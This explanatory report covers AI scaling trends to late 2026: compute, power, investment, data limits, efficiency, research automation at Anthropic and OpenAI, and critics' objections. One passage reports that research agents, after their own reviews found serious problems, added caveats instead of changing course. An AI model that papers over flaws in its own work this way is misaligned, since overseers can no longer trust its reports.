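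The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal in computing power to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. That is more than all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. Memory is a growing part of the problem and made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

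### Electricity and buildings

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. It forecast that electric power would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second.

A nine-month run of that size would need about 21 million H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents in data centres that drew 1.9 gigawatts, so the run would need about 24 gigawatts at the same efficiency. But OpenAI's power capacity had tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so its computing power per watt grew by about a third a year. If that continued for four more years, the run would need 7 or 8 gigawatts. Today's largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, so a developer would have to build a site several times larger or link several sites.

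A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no other project overtakes Hyperion, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months. Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

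The 2024 forecast still looks attainable. If training Astra took about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, developers would need to increase that number 250-fold in four years, or about fourfold a year, to meet the forecast. That is slower than the trend since 2020, but training would have to use a much larger share of the available chips and buildings than it does now.

### Investment and revenue

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, most of it on data centres and the chips in them.

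They can no longer pay for much more of this out of their current income. The four spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment in nine months, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to calculations by the finance site hisse.net in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Investors have noticed, and the companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their quarterly results, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year before.

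Further growth therefore depends on borrowing and sales. Bank of America estimates capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion for 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet expects to spend much more in 2027. Oracle, which also builds data centres for AI companies, expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

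The best argument for continued spending is that customers are paying. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. By the third quarter it was spending almost $40 billion a year on computation, so its revenue was at least comparable to its largest cost. Data-centre owners need many such customers. Equipment that costs $1 trillion and lasts five years has to earn $200 billion a year to cover its purchase price, before electricity and interest.

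Even strong sales couldn't support recent growth rates for long. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computation each year would require them to raise capital spending about 2.7-fold a year, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

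Epoch AI's 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, judged that every major trend could continue to 2030. It listed changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research as the most credible reasons AI development might depart from trend. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* acknowledges that Google DeepMind commissioned the report, but the list has held up well. Spending has stayed on trend, and investor sentiment now looks like a more immediate risk than energy shortages.

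### Will the text run out?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text by about 2026. They later revised the date, partly because filtered web pages proved more useful than expected and models can learn from the same text several times. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the revised estimate is that the stock contains about 300 trillion tokens and will run out between 2026 and 2032.

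Under the Chinchilla rule of twenty tokens per parameter and the 6ND formula, a run with C operations should use roughly D = √(20C/6) tokens. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ needs about 820 trillion, almost three times the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If runs grow fivefold a year from Astra's estimated size, demand will exceed that stock around the end of 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more tokens, to make them cheaper to run, will reach the limit sooner.

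They have several ways to respond:

- **Repetition.** Experiments suggest that about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, after which the benefit fades. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be enough for the 2030 run.
- **Larger models.** A developer can spend the computation on parameters instead. By DeepMind's published formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations on only 300 trillion tokens would have about a sixth more avoidable loss than one with all the text it wanted. But the model would have 110 trillion parameters, which would make it very expensive to use, and the formula comes from far smaller runs.
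- **Synthetic data.** In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that it trained Astra partly on data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It uses other models to write examples in languages and subjects where data are scarce.
- **Other media.** Astra's training data include more than a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI used the audiovisual material through captions, transcripts and similar text, so much of what a video shows may not have reached the model.

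Synthetic data works best where there is a way to filter out mistakes. Software can discard faulty proofs, but a model that writes a thousand history essays may just repeat its own errors. RL also works best where mistakes can be caught, and it produces new training data with every attempt as long as developers have enough good tasks. OpenAI pays experienced professionals to create examples of office work, which suggests that it regards such tasks as scarcer than text.

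The limited supply of text is therefore likely to make progress more expensive before stopping it. The shortage is most serious in subjects where people have written little and software can't check the answers.

### Was the fast progress a one-time gain?

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on later training, so they could greatly increase RL without adding much to the total cost. Some forecasters argued that progress would slow once RL could no longer grow this way, and expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months by 2027.

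The table shows what it costs to triple the computation for later training, assuming that pretraining stays the same.

| Later training, as a share of pretraining | Increase in total computation from tripling it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 182% |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the computation used for training after pretraining tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of the computation used for pretraining to 100 percent in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year.

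That year has passed, and the slowdown hasn't appeared in the main measures. On 5 November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that its capability index was rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. METR's new suite gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

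The forecast was wrong about the timing, but its arithmetic still holds, because RL can't keep growing faster than the total budget. Other sources of progress seem to have taken over in 2026, including better pretraining at OpenAI and AI's help with research. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work has also risen slowly, so a slowdown may have begun where the popular charts don't measure it.

Even if the gain was one-time, it was large. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons are about 11 times longer than they would otherwise have been, and a later slowdown wouldn't reverse that.

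### Getting more from the same computation

Developers also learn to reach the same result with less computation. Estimates of this gain range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

The low estimates track the computation a model needs to reach a fixed pretraining loss, which has halved roughly every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. These estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, including the tenfold reduction that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods.

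The high estimates compare the computation used to train a leading model with what a later model needs to match its test scores. They include gains from better data and later training, but also count help from larger models as efficiency. If a large model writes training data for a small one, the small model's total doesn't include the large model's computation. The small model may also match the large model's test scores but do worse on unfamiliar work.

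How much progress would continue if computation stopped growing depends heavily on whether efficiency grows threefold or 60-fold a year. If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined growth is 15-fold, and efficiency contributes 41 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows 60-fold, it contributes 72 percent. The threefold figure is the safer guide to new abilities, because reproducing last year's best model with less computation is easier than building next year's. Either rate might also fall if computation became scarce, since researchers find efficiency improvements by running large experiments.

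### The cost of running long tasks

Long tasks are expensive partly because of how attention works. To write each new token, a model reads stored vectors for all the earlier ones. For Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, Epoch AI's figures imply that these vectors take up about 35 kilobytes per token. At 128,000 tokens, the chips have to read about 4.5 gigabytes for each new token.

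Epoch AI estimated that if all the world's Blackwell chips ran this model, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request. With 128,000 tokens of input, the estimate falls to 500 million a second. These chips provided about 40 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. If each agent generates 35 tokens a second, the lower figure is enough for about 14 million agents at once, compared with around 30 million software engineers worldwide.

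Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. Better hardware and software may narrow the gap. A later Epoch AI index found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computation. But heavy users' demand is growing even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. The median was $2,400 a day in October, and six more months of doubling would raise it to more than $150,000 per researcher per day, so this growth can't continue for long.

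Failed attempts raise the cost of each completed task. If an attempt costs $500 and one in five succeeds, each success costs an average of $2,500, plus the cost of checking the work. Companies will pay that for a valuable piece of engineering but not for processing an expense claim. An assistant could therefore be able to do most office work several years before it is cheap enough to use for most of it.

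### If spending stops rising in 2028

The table assumes that the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold annually until 2028, when world spending on AI chips levels off. It also assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year and that old chips stay in use. Capacity is shown as a multiple of the amount added in 2028.

| Year | Capacity added | Total capacity | Growth in total |
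|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5× |
| 2029 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.9× |
| 2030 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 1.7× |
| 2031 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 1.6× |
| 2032 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 1.6× |

Total capacity in 2032 would be about eight times that of 2028, compared with 39 times if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year. This fits Epoch AI's view that a slowdown in spending wouldn't halt growth in 2029.

Training runs could no longer grow fivefold a year unless they used a larger share of the chips each year. If they grew 1.7-fold a year and efficiency still improved threefold, the combined growth would be about fivefold a year instead of 15-fold, or about 60 percent of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons depended only on this combined growth, their doubling time would lengthen from four months to about seven, close to METR's average since 2019. If efficiency improved only twofold a year, because researchers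 had less computation for experiments, the doubling time would be about nine months.

A fall in spending would slow growth further. But even if buyers halved their spending in 2029, total computing capacity would still grow by about 45 percent that year, because chips bought in earlier years would keep running.

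## How much does AI speed up its own development?

Forecasts for 2031 or 2036 usually extend current trends, which depend on how fast researchers improve the models. If AI assistants speed up that research, the trends will steepen. For example, the 80% horizon on real work still has to grow 150-fold. That would take about two and a half years at the current pace, but about 15 months if the pace doubled. Faster research would also produce better assistants sooner, which might speed up research further. In some of the economic models mentioned in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

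### What counts as a speed-up

A research speed-up of 2 means that a developer makes in one year the progress that would have taken two years without AI's help. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so people tend to estimate the speed-up from things that are easier to count.

One of these is code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose, for example, that output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything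 else. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then gives 2.8 times the output. If half the new code is padding, the figure falls to 2.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, but the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may have dropped out, so the measured benefit could be much too low (METR, 2026).

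A developer's models may also improve faster than before for reasons other than AI's help with research, such as a new training method. Faster improvement is therefore evidence that AI is speeding up research only if other causes can't explain it. Full automation, where AI does all the research, is a much stronger condition, because a company could double its pace while people still chose every research direction.

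### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to the passages thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and data on spending and headcount. They also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

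METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

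METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast. The full effect is probably somewhat larger, since AI was already helping researchers somewhat before October 2025.

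AI still speeds up its own development mostly by assisting people, and METR found only early signs of important autonomous contributions. One researcher, quoted by Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said promising directions had been found because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

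METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computation and data that might hold back progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of serious ones, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing:

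- estimates of how much training had accelerated
- the division of progress between computation, data and algorithms
- forecasts for future models
- the analysis of several bottlenecks

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The public can examine the benchmark trend, but has to take the 80 percent figure and the finding about bottlenecks largely on trust.

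### Other explanations

Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, where it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 and that its models hadn't reached the company's threshold of two years of progress in one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points out that the company's report covered events only up to 15 July. It therefore left out roughly the last three and a half months of the progress that METR measured. When METR analysed Anthropic's private numbers, it got a factor of 1.97, only just under 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from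 its next models.

Toby Ord has the best objection to the benchmark evidence. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he estimates an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. His objection is compatible with METR's finding that training computation didn't grow faster overall, because steady growth over several years can still arrive in a few large steps. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, it alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

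Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR's conclusion rests mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which are just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version gave about 2. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after checking what he could against public data. These checks make a chance result unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about the cause.

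Progress had accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. People developed the training method behind reasoning models, so a doubling of the pace isn't by itself evidence of automation. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its rivals instead of its own past, so the company may partly have been catching up.

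Companies can also speed up AI development by spending more on research inputs, including staff, data and computation for experiments. OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in pretraining in 2026 mostly to such spending, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, adds in a footnote to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models.

The work of AI agents is also partly a purchased input. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent-workday. Its agents' daily work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a news summary of the company's figures. If research goes faster because a company pays for 11 times as much agent time, some of the gain will last only as long as the company can keep increasing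 its budget.

OpenAI's results also suggest that all this extra work has had a modest effect so far. On the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the trend since late 2024. The comparison understates OpenAI's speedup in one way, because the earlier period already includes the rapid gains from reasoning models. Better research also takes months to show up in a finished model.

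### Which parts of research can AI do?

OpenAI's agents are much better at some parts of research than others. OpenAI reports that they succeed unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 72 percent at answering technical questions, 29 percent at building environments for training and testing, and 25 percent at writing inference and serving code. The low rate for building environments matters because RL depends on a large supply of good ones.

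OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computation. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its staff is as good as a full team without them, the agents are equivalent to a two-thirds increase in staff. By the same reasoning, the second answer makes them equivalent to 43 percent more computation. These are still opinions, but asking people what they would give up may produce more careful answers than asking how much faster they feel. Both figures are far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls.

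People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's safety and post-training specialists credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining specialists had worked out ideas with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

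AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* directly tested that kind of judgement. Agents were given six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of API credit to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. They left more than half of their API budget unspent.

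There were only two cases. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also predate GPT-6 Astra. But failures of this kind would keep people in charge of research even if agents wrote all the code.

By Anthropic's measurements, Claude was leading almost none of the company's research work at the start of 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising. On Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic designed both measures, and a score of 62.8 percent doesn't mean that the model can replace that share of the staff.

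In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of even the four-to-eight-hour tasks. An automated researcher would also have to choose good problems and abandon bad ideas, so meeting the 2028 target will take more than better success rates on the same tasks.

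### How bottlenecks limit the speed-up

Suppose that AI makes 70 percent of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 7 days for the first part and 30 for the second, or 37 in all. It goes about 2.7 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
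|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 70 percent of the work, the whole project can't go more than 3.3 times as fast, even if the AI is infinitely fast. In the 37-day project, the work that AI doesn't speed up takes 81 percent of the time, so further improvements to coding would save little. This is one reason a person can feel 12 times as productive at some tasks while the company moves only twice as fast.

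The limit on the overall speed-up rises when AI takes over new kinds of work. If AI also made the remaining 30 percent twice as fast, the project would take 22 days and the speed-up would be 4.5. Researchers can also reorganise their work around the tasks AI has made faster, such as by testing ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to test.

If people needed 10 extra days to find and correct the agents' mistakes, the project would take 47 days and the speed-up would fall to 2.1. Experiments also limit the speed-up, because a training run that needs 10,000 chips for a month still needs them when an agent launches it. Better judgement could reduce the number of runs, and smaller experiments can sometimes replace large ones. But if thousands of agents all have ideas to test, they will run out of computation before they run out of ideas. OpenAI expects computation to become more of a constraint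 as other bottlenecks ease.

Faster research also doesn't speed up all progress, because some comes from using more computation, and AI research assistants do little to speed up the building of chip factories. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering gave only about a 1.15-fold to 1.2-fold speed-up in overall progress. It attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress to better methods. At 60 percent, developing methods 2.7 times as fast would make overall progress about twice as fast, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2.0. This matches METR's estimate, but the inputs are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

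### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI that speeds up AI research won't necessarily lead to an explosion of progress. Each improvement helps with the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. A simple model from the economics of growth shows what matters. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

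When humans do all the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire researchers. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of AI methods doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Then R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, progress slows unless companies add more chips or other inputs.

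Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. The table shows how the next ones would go.

| λ − β | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 10.6 months |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 6.1 months |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 2 months |

In the middle row, the feedback sustains itself but is slow. It takes ten doublings, or about five years, for the pace to double. The bottom row is much closer to the explosion that some researchers fear. Small differences in the exponents lead to very different outcomes over ten years, and nobody knows their values for language models with any precision.

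The model also assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't true yet. While people remain a bottleneck, better AI adds less to R, so the feedback is weaker. The feedback could strengthen suddenly when AI takes over the last few tasks that people do. In the earlier table, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100 as the automated share goes from 90 to 99 percent.

The doubling METR reports at Anthropic could be a one-time gain from AI speeding up coding, leaving the company with a permanently faster but steady pace, or it could be an early stage of growth that keeps accelerating. Rodriguez describes what accelerating growth could look like, with two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR thinks the speed-up may already be increasing, but one year of data isn't enough to tell.

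Pachocki thinks that research on pretraining algorithms could bring a sudden change. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics soon after an upgrade, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but argues that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. An AI that found several such ideas could bring large gains without years of extra labour.

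The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas developers have to test a promising change to pretraining at increasing scale. Even if AI produced excellent ideas, the supply of chips would limit how many developers could test. AI is more likely to speed up its own development sharply if many of the missing ideas show their value in small experiments than if developers need the largest runs to tell good ideas from bad ones.

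## Why do some researchers expect this route to fall short?

Some of the people who built modern AI think language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes two closely related doubts: further scaling may stop bringing gains, or the gains may continue but lead to something short of general intelligence. Most of the critics below are more concerned with the second, so rising benchmark scores alone don't refute them. They are also mostly arguing about human-level intelligence, which is a more demanding goal than an assistant for computer-based work, so such an assistant could still be built even if they are right about language models.

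### Can a model learn about the world from text?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that an agent can't plan without a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. In a talk covered by Brown University (2026), he called for training on images, video, audio and scientific data, and described the industry's bet on language models as "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative, so both he and the companies he criticises have a financial stake in the answer.

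His case rests partly on the fact that people rarely write down what every reader already knows. AAAI (2025), a report by the main association of AI researchers, adds that an agent that only reads or watches typically learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what.

LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 that no model trained on text, however large, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed no text explained this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The Othello experiment had also shown that a network can work out the state of a board from lists of moves alone. So a model can learn more about the world from text than LeCun thought, because it can infer a good deal that nobody wrote down.

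LeCun's argument is stronger for physical tasks. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called language models "completely useless" on real signals such as video and industrial sensors, and pointed to the absence of domestic robots. But most computer-based work consists of working with text, code and screens. Interviewed by Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun agreed that today's models are useful and have a market.

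His other well-known argument concerns errors. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is one in a thousand, then P, the chance that a 10,000-token answer is correct, is about one in 22,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model can never recover from an error. DeepSeek's R1-Zero often went back to correct a step, and it became about five times as accurate while its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. This is the opposite of what the formula predicts. The argument still applies to mistakes that an agent doesn't notice, and the desktop agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent very little of their effort on recovery and repair.

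### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen after it speaks. In normal use, it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and its parameters don't change even when a user's reply is unexpected. Sutton wants a learner that predicts, acts, sees the result and adjusts for as long as it runs.

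Sutton also rejects the common reply that imitation gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience. He argues that a starting belief has to be about something one can later check, and that text prediction has no goal that would make one action better than another.

This is a fairly good description of a base model but a poor one of how developers now train agents. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts at problems that have a right answer. Patel raised the example of mathematics, and Sutton answered that mathematics is different because the consequences of a step can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. Coding agents are in between, because they run a test and read what happened, but inside a computer that behaves the same way every time.

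The best historical evidence for Sutton is AlphaGo. It began by imitating human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which used none, beat it by 100 games to 0. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge needn't do harm in principle, but says that in practice researchers become attached to it and a more scalable method overtakes them. But a Go program can play itself millions of times under perfect rules. OpenAI's *Universe* project tried to train programs in general computer use without human text. It failed because the programs had no starting point, and nobody has yet made this approach work.

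### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this standard, a program that plays a game very well after a million rounds may be less intelligent than a person who plays it decently after ten. He designed the ARC puzzles to test this efficiency. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

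Chollet said in 2024 that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money and attention away from other ideas. Afifi-Sabet repeats the claim in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and adds that no language model has come close on ARC-AGI. The point about ARC-AGI is out of date, because ARC Prize has verified a score of 98 percent on the original puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on the original puzzles, Chollet called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks.

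His definition has held up better than his forecast. A test score doesn't show how much the model practiced on similar puzzles, and a developer can generate millions of puzzles in the style of a famous test. A high score on unfamiliar puzzles shows that the trained model can adapt, but not that it acquired that ability efficiently.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the scaling era at OpenAI before founding a rival, Safe Superintelligence, makes a related argument. In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first, because developers train them on every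 contest problem they can find and then generate more.

He thinks this may explain why models pass hard tests and then make silly mistakes. For example, a coding model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when told about the second, it brings back the first. RL may make models too single-minded. Without quite intending to, developers may also choose training environments that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

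Sutskever doesn't believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything, and he expects a return to research. He says the original Transformer experiments used no more than 64 GPUs, so the next important idea may not need an enormous budget to demonstrate. His view could still fit the claim, because an idea that improved the training of a pretrained language model would count as one of the additions the claim allows. He has an idea of what is missing but won't discuss it, so outsiders can't judge it.

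In the year since that interview, the evidence for his view has been mixed. Test scores and time horizons kept rising quickly, but performance was uneven on METR's judgement tasks and in Epoch AI's office trial, as his example of the two students would suggest.

### Reliability and reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks for more than two decades. In a 2025 lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and pointed out that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's Law, rather than laws of nature. People have told him for 25 years that a little more data would fix the problems. In his view, the models lack a reliable way to represent facts and reason about them, so more training makes failures rarer but doesn't remove their cause.

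The models' mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence that they can reason, because imitation in any ordinary sense doesn't explain a new proof. But those results show little about reliability, and Marcus has good evidence for his doubts about that. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI, the length of task that models complete with 80% success, is still only minutes, and it has grown slowly.

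Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also objected to METR's time horizons in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length, so they thought one could assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each right. The problem is worse for songwriting, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah". This is a fair criticism of any single horizon, but a weaker one of the trend, because METR gives successive models the same tasks and the horizons kept rising for more than a year after Marcus and Davis wrote.

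### How much more data do models need than people?

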